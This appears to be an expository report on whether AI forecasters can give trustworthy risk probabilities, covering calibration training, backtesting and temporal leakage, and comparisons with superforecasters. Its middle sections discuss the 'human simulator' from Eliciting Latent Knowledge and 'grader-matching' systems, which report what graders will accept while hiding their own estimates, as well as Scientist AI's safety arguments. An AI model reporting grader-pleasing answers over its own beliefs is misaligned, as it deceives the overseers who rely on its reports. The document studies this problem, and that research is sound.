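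Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. They compared the result with the base model and with a version trained only for correctness. They then tested all three on six unfamiliar sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

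| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness had errors of 0.37 and 0.46, almost exactly what it would have got by stating 100% confidence every time. Adding the Brier score nearly eliminated the error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also made the stated confidence more consistent across runs that reached the same answer. On unfamiliar questions, the error was less than half that of the model trained only for correctness, but still seven times the error on familiar questions.

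The trained model's discrimination carried over to unfamiliar questions much better than its calibration did. It gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time on familiar questions and 68% on unfamiliar ones, but its confidence levels on the unfamiliar questions were inaccurate. A risk analyst would therefore trust the system's ranking of ten hospitals more than its figure for any of them.

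A different training method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* left a similar gap. The researchers averaged the stated confidence over the runs that gave the most common answer. Calibration training reduced the error of this average from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar questions and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones.

### Questions that nobody can grade

The "unfamiliar" questions in these experiments all had known answers, and the training also required known answers. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related method in which the model bets on its own answers. The paper describes it as an advantage that the method requires only a measure of whether each answer is correct, but nobody has such a measure for the hospital question.

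Very different systems can earn the same reward. A candid system reports its own estimate, while a grader-matching system reports whatever number the grader would accept. On questions about past elections or last year's cybercrime losses, the grader checks the published result, so the grader-matching system does best by working out that result and how sure of it to be. Both systems then give the same answers, so training favours neither. On the hospital question, the grader can only compare answers with the opinions of security specialists. If the specialists would accept 20% and the system's own analysis points to 60%, the candid system states 60% and the grader-matching system states 20%.

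The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of a camera, and the AI might predict this even though everything looks normal to the owners. The owners want to train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", but they can only reward answers in cases they can judge themselves. A "direct translator" would answer from the AI's own model of the vault, while a "human simulator" would give the answer that a person watching the cameras would believe. The two give the same answers in every case the owners judge correctly, but differ in the cases where the owners most need help.

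One reply is to make the human simulator harder to learn, for instance by penalising complicated or slow ways of producing an answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several such penalties and, for each, described a situation in which it would fail. If the AI's model of the world is very unlike a person's, translating it could be more complicated than simulating a person.

They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. A more optimistic view is that ordinary training may produce candid systems without one. Damani and colleagues' results give this some support, since calibration learned in training partly carried over to new subjects. But a grader-matching system would have done equally well on the unfamiliar questions, because those had answer keys too.

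Researchers could also include past questions on which the specialists agreed and were wrong. This would penalise a system that repeats specialist opinion, but it would not detect one that predicts what a particular grader will accept, because a grader who knows the outcome will accept the true answer. The other two ways of obtaining a confidence, token probabilities and repeated asking, have the same problem. They measure how likely the system is to give an answer, and a system that predicts the grader may be very likely to give the acceptable one.

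The system may also have no single expectation to report, since the same answer can score 0.149 or 0.732 depending on the text before it. If so, there is less reason to worry that the system is holding back a better estimate, but also less reason for the analyst to rely on the number it states.

### Scientist AI

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed from the start to answer questions candidly. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), Bengio launched LawZero that June with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets an output of 0.05. The Predictor is non-agentic, meaning it would have no goals of its own to pursue through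 its answers.

The design uses the training data to separate what is true from what people say. Developers would record measurements, computed results and proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as statements someone made. If a security firm claimed that a fifth of ransomware attacks succeed, the data would record as fact only that the firm said so on a certain date. Whether the claim is true would be a separate, unobserved variable, and the Predictor would assign it a probability based on how well it explains the rest of the evidence. An analyst could then ask the Predictor how likely the claim is to be true, rather than what a specialist would say about it.

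The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a set of initial probabilities and updating them on the evidence. In symbols, the target for a statement *y* in context *x* is

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

where *P*₀ is the prior (the initial probabilities), which favours simpler accounts of how the world works, and *D*ₙ is the data. As Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out, this number is mathematically determined even for things that nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions. So the hospital question would have a correct answer in this sense, though not the sense in which a fifth of repeated attacks would succeed. With a bad prior or poor data, the posterior would be wrong about hospitals, and a perfect Predictor would repeat the mistake. Nobody could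 check the match directly either, since calculating the exact posterior is infeasible.

Training must also never reward a Predictor for the effects of its forecasts, such as bringing about a preferred result. A forecast can change what it describes, for example if a warning prompts the hospital to improve its defences. The Predictor may take this into account. Ideally, the system would release a number that remains its forecast after the release, though there could be several such numbers or none.

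According to the accuracy argument, with enough computation, the Predictor will rarely be much more confident than the evidence warrants. For instance, it will rarely state a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. The proof is short because its main premise is that the trained Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask. The proof also assumes that at least one of the models the Predictor considers describes the world correctly, that the data are informative enough, and that the Predictor interprets statements as intended. Even if these premises hold, the Predictor could be overconfident on uncommon kinds of question, which may well include questions about unprecedented disasters.

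Bengio and colleagues make a separate safety argument about Predictors that understate harm. They prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, at any level of error, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated misjudgements that training never rewards, but they acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. As an example, they suppose that 1% of Predictors would get any given safety judgement dangerously wrong. If the errors are independent, the share that would get all of 10,000 such judgements wrong is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't require independence, but this figure does, and the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not fail independently.

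Bengio and colleagues also reply to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their system would explain its forecasts in plain-language statements, each with its own probability, and training would penalise explanations that don't support the forecast. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, since the Predictor could contain information that never appears in its statements, but they argue that their safety result doesn't depend on a full solution.

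In late 2026 Scientist AI was still a design. The 2026 paper specifies what sorting facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it leaves testing its assumptions about language to future work. In late November, LawZero's research page featured two papers on the design and an experiment on whether existing language models detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but no trained Predictor. Potash tested seven models for one kind of consistency that the Predictor is meant to have, but none of them had Scientist AI training.

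## Can the system be tested on past questions?

Researchers can test a system's stated confidence with a backtest, in which they ask it about events that have already happened while trying to withhold everything learned after a chosen date. A backtest can score hundreds of forecasts within hours. The score is meaningful only if the system lacks the later information, and that is hard to ensure when the system was trained on much of the web.

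### How a backtest works

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) ran a typical recent backtest on eight models. They first chose a date, July 1, 2026, after the stated end of every model's main training data.

They then needed questions that someone could have asked on that date. An AI agent searched calendars published before July 1 for upcoming announcements, such as the first estimate of UK economic growth for April to June, due on August 13. A template turned this into a yes-or-no question about whether growth would exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. A fixed rule set the threshold from earlier figures, so the answer could not influence it. Other questions came from news of pending events and from Polymarket, a site where people bet on outcomes. The final set had 287 questions.

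The models researched each question with a search tool meant to return only material published before July 1. The quarter had ended by then, but the statistics office had not released its estimate, so the question was still open.

Each model gave a probability, and the researchers scored it against the outcome. The most accurate model, GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of about 0.17 with the search tool and 0.21 without it, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, the leading models did about as well as the market price.

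### How the answer gets in

The outcome of a past question may be in the system's training data. Developers usually publish a cutoff date for that data, but some of it may be more recent. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden met President Xi that year, and it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered November 15, in San Francisco. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting in October. Still, a model's statement that it has no record of an event is poor evidence that the event is missing from its training data. The stated cutoff may also cover only the first stage of training, with newer data added later. Paleka and colleagues suggest using only events from at least a few months after the cutoff, or from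 after the model's release.

Search tools are another source of leakage. Many backtests have relied on search engine filters that are meant to exclude pages from after a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on 393 past questions from Metaculus, collecting about 100 pages for each. An AI judge rated how much each page revealed about the answer. On Google, at least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and at least one gave strong evidence from after the cutoff date for 71%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 55% and 81%.

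One of these questions, with a cutoff in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. Google also returned a 2016 article on a page whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.24 when it read only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and improved to 0.11 when it read the pages with strong leaks.

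The order of search results can reveal later events even after every page containing later text is removed. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently. Few people outside the field had heard of it then, so its ranking probably reflects the pandemic that followed.

The choice of questions can reveal answers too. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If that question appeared in a backtest run in 2025, the answer had to be "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed until she turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. They propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This rule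 excludes questions like the one about an AI disaster by 2050, because a "yes" could be confirmed before 2050 but a "no" could not.

Questions written from news articles have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One published set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless one had been found. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from this set, without giving it any news. On new multiple-choice questions, it picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. More careful projects can have this problem too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes were visible when some of their questions were written.

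### Keeping later pages out

The most thorough remedy for leaky searches is to save a copy of the web before the answers exist. *Bench to the Future*, by Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) at the forecasting company FutureSearch, took this approach. According to FutureSearch (2026), the third edition, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions, of which 2,015 are yes-or-no and 371 ask for a number. The system has to answer each question as if it were a given date in late April or May 2026. Each question comes with tens of thousands of web pages that FutureSearch collected before the question resolved.

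When a model searches, the software runs a live web search, keeps only the results in the frozen collection, and writes new summaries from the stored pages. The server enforces the cutoff dates, so the model can't get around them by rewording its request. On the yes-or-no questions, Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.116, the best of any single model, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.137 at a low reasoning setting.

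Because the questions and pages stay the same, developers can change one part of a system and see the effect within hours. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) puts the cost at about $1 per forecast for a frontier model. It also warns that a team that keeps tuning its system on the same questions can overfit to them, which is why FutureSearch also enters live tournaments.

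The frozen collection still depends on a live search to rank its pages, so the "wuhan" problem remains. Wang and colleagues avoided it by ranking 20 million archived news pages using only text from before the cutoff. They added live web pages to cover sources missing from the archive. An AI reviewer that saw neither the question nor the answer checked each of these pages for information from after the cutoff, and withheld 16% of about 300,000. A more careful second review of 3,087 pages found 14 leaks that the first had missed. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the models' improvement from searching, which suggests that leaks from the live web explain little of it. *FutureSim* (2026) describes a backtest that also uses an offline news archive, which its developers chose after finding faults in search services' date filters.

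*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects that a frozen collection covers far less than the web that systems search in practice. It proposes filtering the live web instead, but the filter has access to the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues note that this can lead it to remove legitimate evidence. In one case, the filter withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast was correct.

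None of this affects what a model memorized in training. Claude Opus 5 has a training cutoff of May 2026, which overlaps with the question dates in BTF-3, so FutureSearch checked for signs that it had memorized outcomes. The model failed all five questions about events in May 2026, such as who won the Kentucky Derby. Its lead over other models was no larger on the questions closest to its cutoff, and its biggest wins relied on sources from before the question date. FutureSearch found no leaked outcomes, and together the checks are fairly reassuring. But the GPT-4o example shows that direct questions may not reveal everything a model has memorized.

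### Making a model ignore what it remembers

Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work reliably, so researchers have tried checking its reasoning. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduced a system called TimeSPEC. A model first drafts a forecast with its reasons. The system then splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each became public. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which goes through the same check. The final forecast uses only the question and the claims that passed.

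The researchers measured leakage as the share of the reasoning that relied on information from after the cutoff, giving more weight to claims that moved the forecast more. With date-filtered search alone, the share was between 4.7% and 13.1% for three models on 1,942 past questions. TimeSPEC cut this share by 83% to 89%, and the Brier score worsened by at most 0.015.

They also tried three harder tasks with one model, Qwen3.5-35B. Each task has its own performance measure, on which 1 is perfect.

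| Task | Performance, filtered search | Leaked share | Performance, TimeSPEC | Leaked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking company shares | 0.724 | 73.3% | 0.613 | 12.2% |
| Predicting basketball salaries | 0.889 | 61.7% | 0.695 | 12.8% |
| Predicting US Supreme Court rulings | 0.835 | 32.5% | 0.818 | 5.9% |

In the first task, the model ranked five companies by their returns over the six months from December 1, 2019, when nobody could have foreseen the effects of the pandemic. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, so removing the leaks cut the model's apparent skill by about half. The leaks made little difference for the court rulings, which depended mostly on older law.

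*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trained two open Qwen models to leave out later evidence themselves. For each practice question, a model wrote several answers with dated evidence. If any answer used evidence from after the cutoff, training rewarded the model only for using less of it. Once none did, training rewarded accuracy. The share of claims based on later information fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. The method needs dated practice questions for each task. It also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed commercial system.

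Both methods check only what a model writes, but a model can use later information from its training data without stating it. For example, a model trained on data from the pandemic could choose true facts from 2019 that favour the companies that later did well, and each fact would pass the date check. The share rankings give some reason for concern. In a period after their training data ended, the original Qwen models scored 0.476 and 0.497, no better than chance. In the pandemic period, the versions trained with TEMPO scored 0.625 and 0.630 while citing very little later evidence. Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference to genuine forecasting, but it could also come from unstated use of later information or from the pandemic period being easier to predict.

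Training a model only on text from before the cutoff would ensure that it could not remember the answers. Time Machine GPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT were trained this way, but each new cutoff date requires new training. Their results are also weak evidence about the system an analyst uses today, because calibration depends on a model's size, knowledge and later training. It can differ even between current models of similar accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' backtest, Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, but its calibration error was 0.110 compared with 0.058. Either model would be a poor guide to the other's calibration, and a smaller model that knows nothing after 2016 would be a much worse one.

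### Estimating how much leakage flatters a score

If researchers can't remove all the leakage, they can try to estimate its effect. They usually compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and treat a better score on the earlier ones as a sign of memory. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check is unreliable. They gave five leading models questions that all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have remembered an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier of these questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score, probably because a model knows more about the world close to its cutoff. This is a legitimate advantage that fades over time.

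Zhang and Stadie also prove that backtest scores, however many there are, cannot separate this advantage from memory without an outside reference. A model that scores equally well before and after its cutoff may still have benefited from leakage.

Even a vague memory can improve a score a great deal. Let *h* be the forecast that a model would make without leakage and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. If memory moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome, the Brier score improves by

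(*h* − *y*)² × *w*(2 − *w*).

Without any memory of the outcome, a model might give 20% to an event that happened, for a squared-error penalty of 0.64. If a vague memory raises the forecast to 60%, halfway to certainty, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.16. The gain is largest for surprising outcomes that the training data covered well, such as many famous disasters.

One possible way to estimate leakage is to compare the model with a control model that has seen none of the outcomes but whose knowledge fades with time in the same way. Suppose the model's Brier score worsens from 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff to 0.17 on later ones, while the control's score worsens by only 0.02 on the same questions. The remaining 0.03 is the estimated leakage, so the model's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.15. Another approach is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff.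 A jump would suggest leakage, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually across that date, while memory of outcomes should stop abruptly.

To test these methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on documents that were nearly identical, except that only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One document stating the outcome improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The cutoff method detected a jump of 0.052 in the first copy and 0.012 in the second. The first copy's jump was larger than the average true benefit of 0.024, partly because the extra training had also made that copy worse at later questions. So a jump is a sign of leakage, but researchers can't correct a score simply by subtracting the jump.

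The evidence of leakage in commercial models is mixed. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers to past questions with forecasts that two related models had made before the events, and found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. That estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff. A comparison with other companies' models found no significant jump for GPT-5.5 or three other models. The control-model method found no significant leakage in five models, but it could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the model. The best and worst of the eight individual models on BTF-3 are only 0.029 apart, so undetected leakage could change the whole ranking.

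### Letting AI systems write the questions

The safest way to keep a model from recalling the answers is to ask about events from after its release, which requires a steady supply of new questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes how FutureSearch had AI agents write them. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Other agents then rejected any question that did not get the top rating for quality, clarity and ease of resolution. Removing duplicates then left 1,499 questions, all about events in the last months of 2025. In January 2026, three AI agents looked up the outcomes, and a fourth settled their disagreements.

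A human forecaster checked 100 of the questions and found three that had no determinable answer. The researchers therefore estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound, compared with about 92% on Metaculus. The agents recorded the wrong result for four of the 100, so they resolved about 95% correctly, with an uncertainty range of 90% to 98%.

More capable models did better on the full set, as they should if the questions reward skill.

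| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 |

Gemini 3 Pro came out after the October research, so it worked from GPT-5's notes with a false date in its instructions. Its score is therefore partly a backtest. All five models' forecasts were too high on average, at between 37% and 42%, when 29% of the events happened.

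A 5% error rate in the recorded results has little effect on a test of forecasts near 50%, but it can ruin a test of forecasts near 1%. Suppose a system gives a 1% probability to each of 1,000 events, and exactly ten of them happen, so its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If the agents reverse 5% of the results at random, they will record about 9.5 of the ten real events and add about 49.5 false ones. The measured rate will be about 5.9%, and the system will appear to understate the risk about sixfold.

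The actual effect is probably smaller. Of the four errors in the sample, two were questions without an answer, one was a false "no" and one was a false "yes". If about 70 of the 100 correct answers were "no", the false "yes" rate is about 1.4%, and a true rate of 1% would be measured as 2.4%. But this estimate is based on a single error, and the false "yes" rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 8%.

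Checking all 59 recorded "yes" results would correct the errors that matter most and take only about 13 hours, since the human checker averaged 13 minutes per question. Some missed events would remain among the "no" results, but at this error rate they would lower the count by less than one.

### Why a ten-year backtest isn't possible

New questions avoid the memory problem only over short periods. In December 2026, a backtest of a model with a May 2026 cutoff can test forecasts at most seven months ahead. Paleka and colleagues note that this window is shrinking as developers release models sooner after their cutoffs, and that it could disappear if models update their knowledge continuously.

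A ten-year question whose answer is known today has to be forecast as of 2016, by a system with no information about the years since. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a study of consistency, explains that every current model has already learned about those years. Researchers could store today's system and test it in 2036, but by then few people would be relying on it.

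Good results over short periods may not carry over to longer ones. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 with two sets of research software and found no difference on forecasts 30 days ahead. At 60 days, the Brier score was 0.154 with one set and about 0.144 with the other. If a difference can appear when the period doubles from one month to two, a record over a few months is weak support for a forecast about 2050.

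Past questions about technical risk are also scarce. Paleka and colleagues found that 3,353 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a large public test of AI forecasters, concerned security and defence, but 3,220 of those came from a database of armed conflicts and asked whether the number of incidents in a country would rise. The 1,499 automated questions fell into 12 topic groups, including hurricanes, court cases and space launches, but no group was about cyberattacks or AI accidents.

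Past records provide few usable answers about how often ransomware attacks on hospitals succeed, because hospitals have little reason to publicise attacks that failed. A backtest could instead have the system forecast whether a named hospital would report a break-in by a certain date. But such reports also depend on how often criminals attack that hospital and whether it discloses break-ins, so a system could forecast them well and still be wrong about the success rate.

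## Does accuracy on answerable questions carry over to unresolved ones?

Backtests and live contests mostly cover ordinary events over a few months. A good record on them is useful to a risk analyst only if forecasters who do well on such questions also do well on questions about rarer and more distant events.

### Where AI forecasters stood in late 2026

On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems were about level with the best human forecasters by late 2026. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

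The points are calculated with the logarithmic score. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the AI team by 20 points, which on yes-or-no questions means they typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the AI team did. Metaculus reported that the lead had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026.

The p-value doesn't show that the teams are equally good. The p-value and the size of the gap together imply a standard error of about 3 points, so the summer result is compatible with a true lead of 6 points for either team, though not with the 20-point lead of 2025. The result also applies only to a team of the best systems. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points.

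People and machines also compete in the Metaculus Cup. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that they held the top two places at the end of the contest. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, regards these contests as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Cup points add up across questions, so a machine that answers every question and updates its forecasts daily has an advantage over a person who has less time to spend on them.

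ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public test, draws some of its questions from prediction platforms and generates others from statistics such as share prices and conflict counts. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the platform questions. But the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, and its method of comparing them with today's systems becomes less reliable over time.

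Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It argues that many of the platform questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. It also argues that the leading systems may largely be repeating market prices, and cites a correlation of 0.994 that the institute had found for an older model. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its second objection matters for risk estimates because nobody runs a market on the hospital question, so a system could not answer it by repeating market prices.

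### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct attempt to connect short-run accuracy with long-run judgement studied people rather than AI systems. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists. Its 172 questions ranged from AI benchmark scores within two years to human extinction by 2100. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with their own group, worked in teams that mixed superforecasters with specialists, and finally read another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. On questions that would take a long time to resolve, they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

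By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. On these, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

However, the typical participant failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone can therefore build a good record on such questions by expecting little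 to change, but forecasts of disaster concern the cases where that expectation is wrong.

Expecting little to change in AI was a mistake. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
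| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Multiplying the ratios between the columns gives evidence of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts, but this treats the four events as independent. All four depend on the pace of AI progress, so the real evidence is much weaker. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, so they did not simply underestimate new technology in general. For example, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

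The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently see more or less danger than the least accurate quarter.

### What a correlation of zero leaves open

The tournament compared short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs, because nobody can score the long-run forecasts yet. It therefore doesn't show that short-run accuracy is irrelevant to long-run forecasts. Accurate forecasters could be much better at judging distant risks without tending to give higher or lower estimates than less accurate forecasters.

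Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 5%. Three good forecasters say 4%, 5% and 6%, and three poor ones say 1%, 5% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so the correlation between skill and belief is zero. Yet the good forecasters are off by 0.7 percentage points on average and the poor ones by 2.7.

Luck can also hide a real connection, because a participant's score on only 38 questions, some of them closely related, partly reflects chance. If a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. That is roughly the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people. The participants were also a select group, which can weaken a correlation, just as a study of professional basketball players would probably find little connection between height and scoring.

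Accurate forecasters did not consistently give lower or higher estimates of extinction risk, so the tournament provides no reason to prefer low or high estimates. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters. The experts forecast AI benchmark results more accurately, but this supports only the part of their argument that concerns AI capabilities. A specialist can be right about capabilities and wrong about whether people would lose control of the technology.

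More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 results will extend the record from three years to eight, which is still far short of 2100.

### A record in one subject may not help in another

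According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the top human and AI forecasters have both continued to underestimate AI every year since 2022. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, 2026).

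In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

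Superforecasters may have underestimated how soon AI would catch up with them. In a survey published in February 2026, they expected AI to beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters, though matching them is a lower bar than beating them. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had come closer in October 2025, when it extended the trend in scores in a straight line and projected parity in late 2026.

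Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think AI needs a special explanation. A single misjudgement about the pace of progress can cause a run of misses, and a good forecaster will sometimes make that mistake. This defence was reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker now because forecasters had several chances to correct their view of the pace and their later forecasts were still too low.

By contrast, people who forecast AI capabilities well are weaker on politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021. Most of the technical predictions came true, such as the progression from text predictors to chatbots to agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Nardo argues that extending trends works for technical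 progress but either can't be applied to politics or gives the wrong answer.

To forecast whether AI will cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, a system has to judge what AI will be able to do, who will use it, and how governments and companies will respond. A superforecaster's record and an AI researcher's record support different parts of this forecast.

Averages across subjects can hide such differences. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. More detailed analysis found that forecasts were consistently too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. An analyst should therefore look for a record on questions close to the one at hand, even if it is much shorter than the overall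 record.

### Conditional and causal questions

AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025, according to Alexander. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected gradual improvement. The institute was working on a better measurement.

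Real events rarely allow a fair test of such forecasts, so the institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which several societies build cities, develop technology and fight wars. As in the SimCity experiment, models read a report on a saved game, and researchers can then replay the game many times.

Suppose the question is whether a society will be rich by turn 150 if it becomes a republic. Researchers can get the observational answer by counting how often the society is rich by then in replays where it becomes a republic without intervention, though it may already have been doing well in those replays. To get the causal answer, they load the saved game, change the government to a republic and leave everything else alone. They can then score a model's forecast against either answer.

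In June 2026 Lee and colleagues tried this with two changes, switching a society to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They treated the trials as demonstrations because there were too few cases to measure causal skill. By November they had replayed eight games 1,000 times each from turn 60, and they used the replays for observational conditions. Each of 24 models gave the probability of a later event, then gave it again after the researchers revealed one fact about what happened after turn 60.

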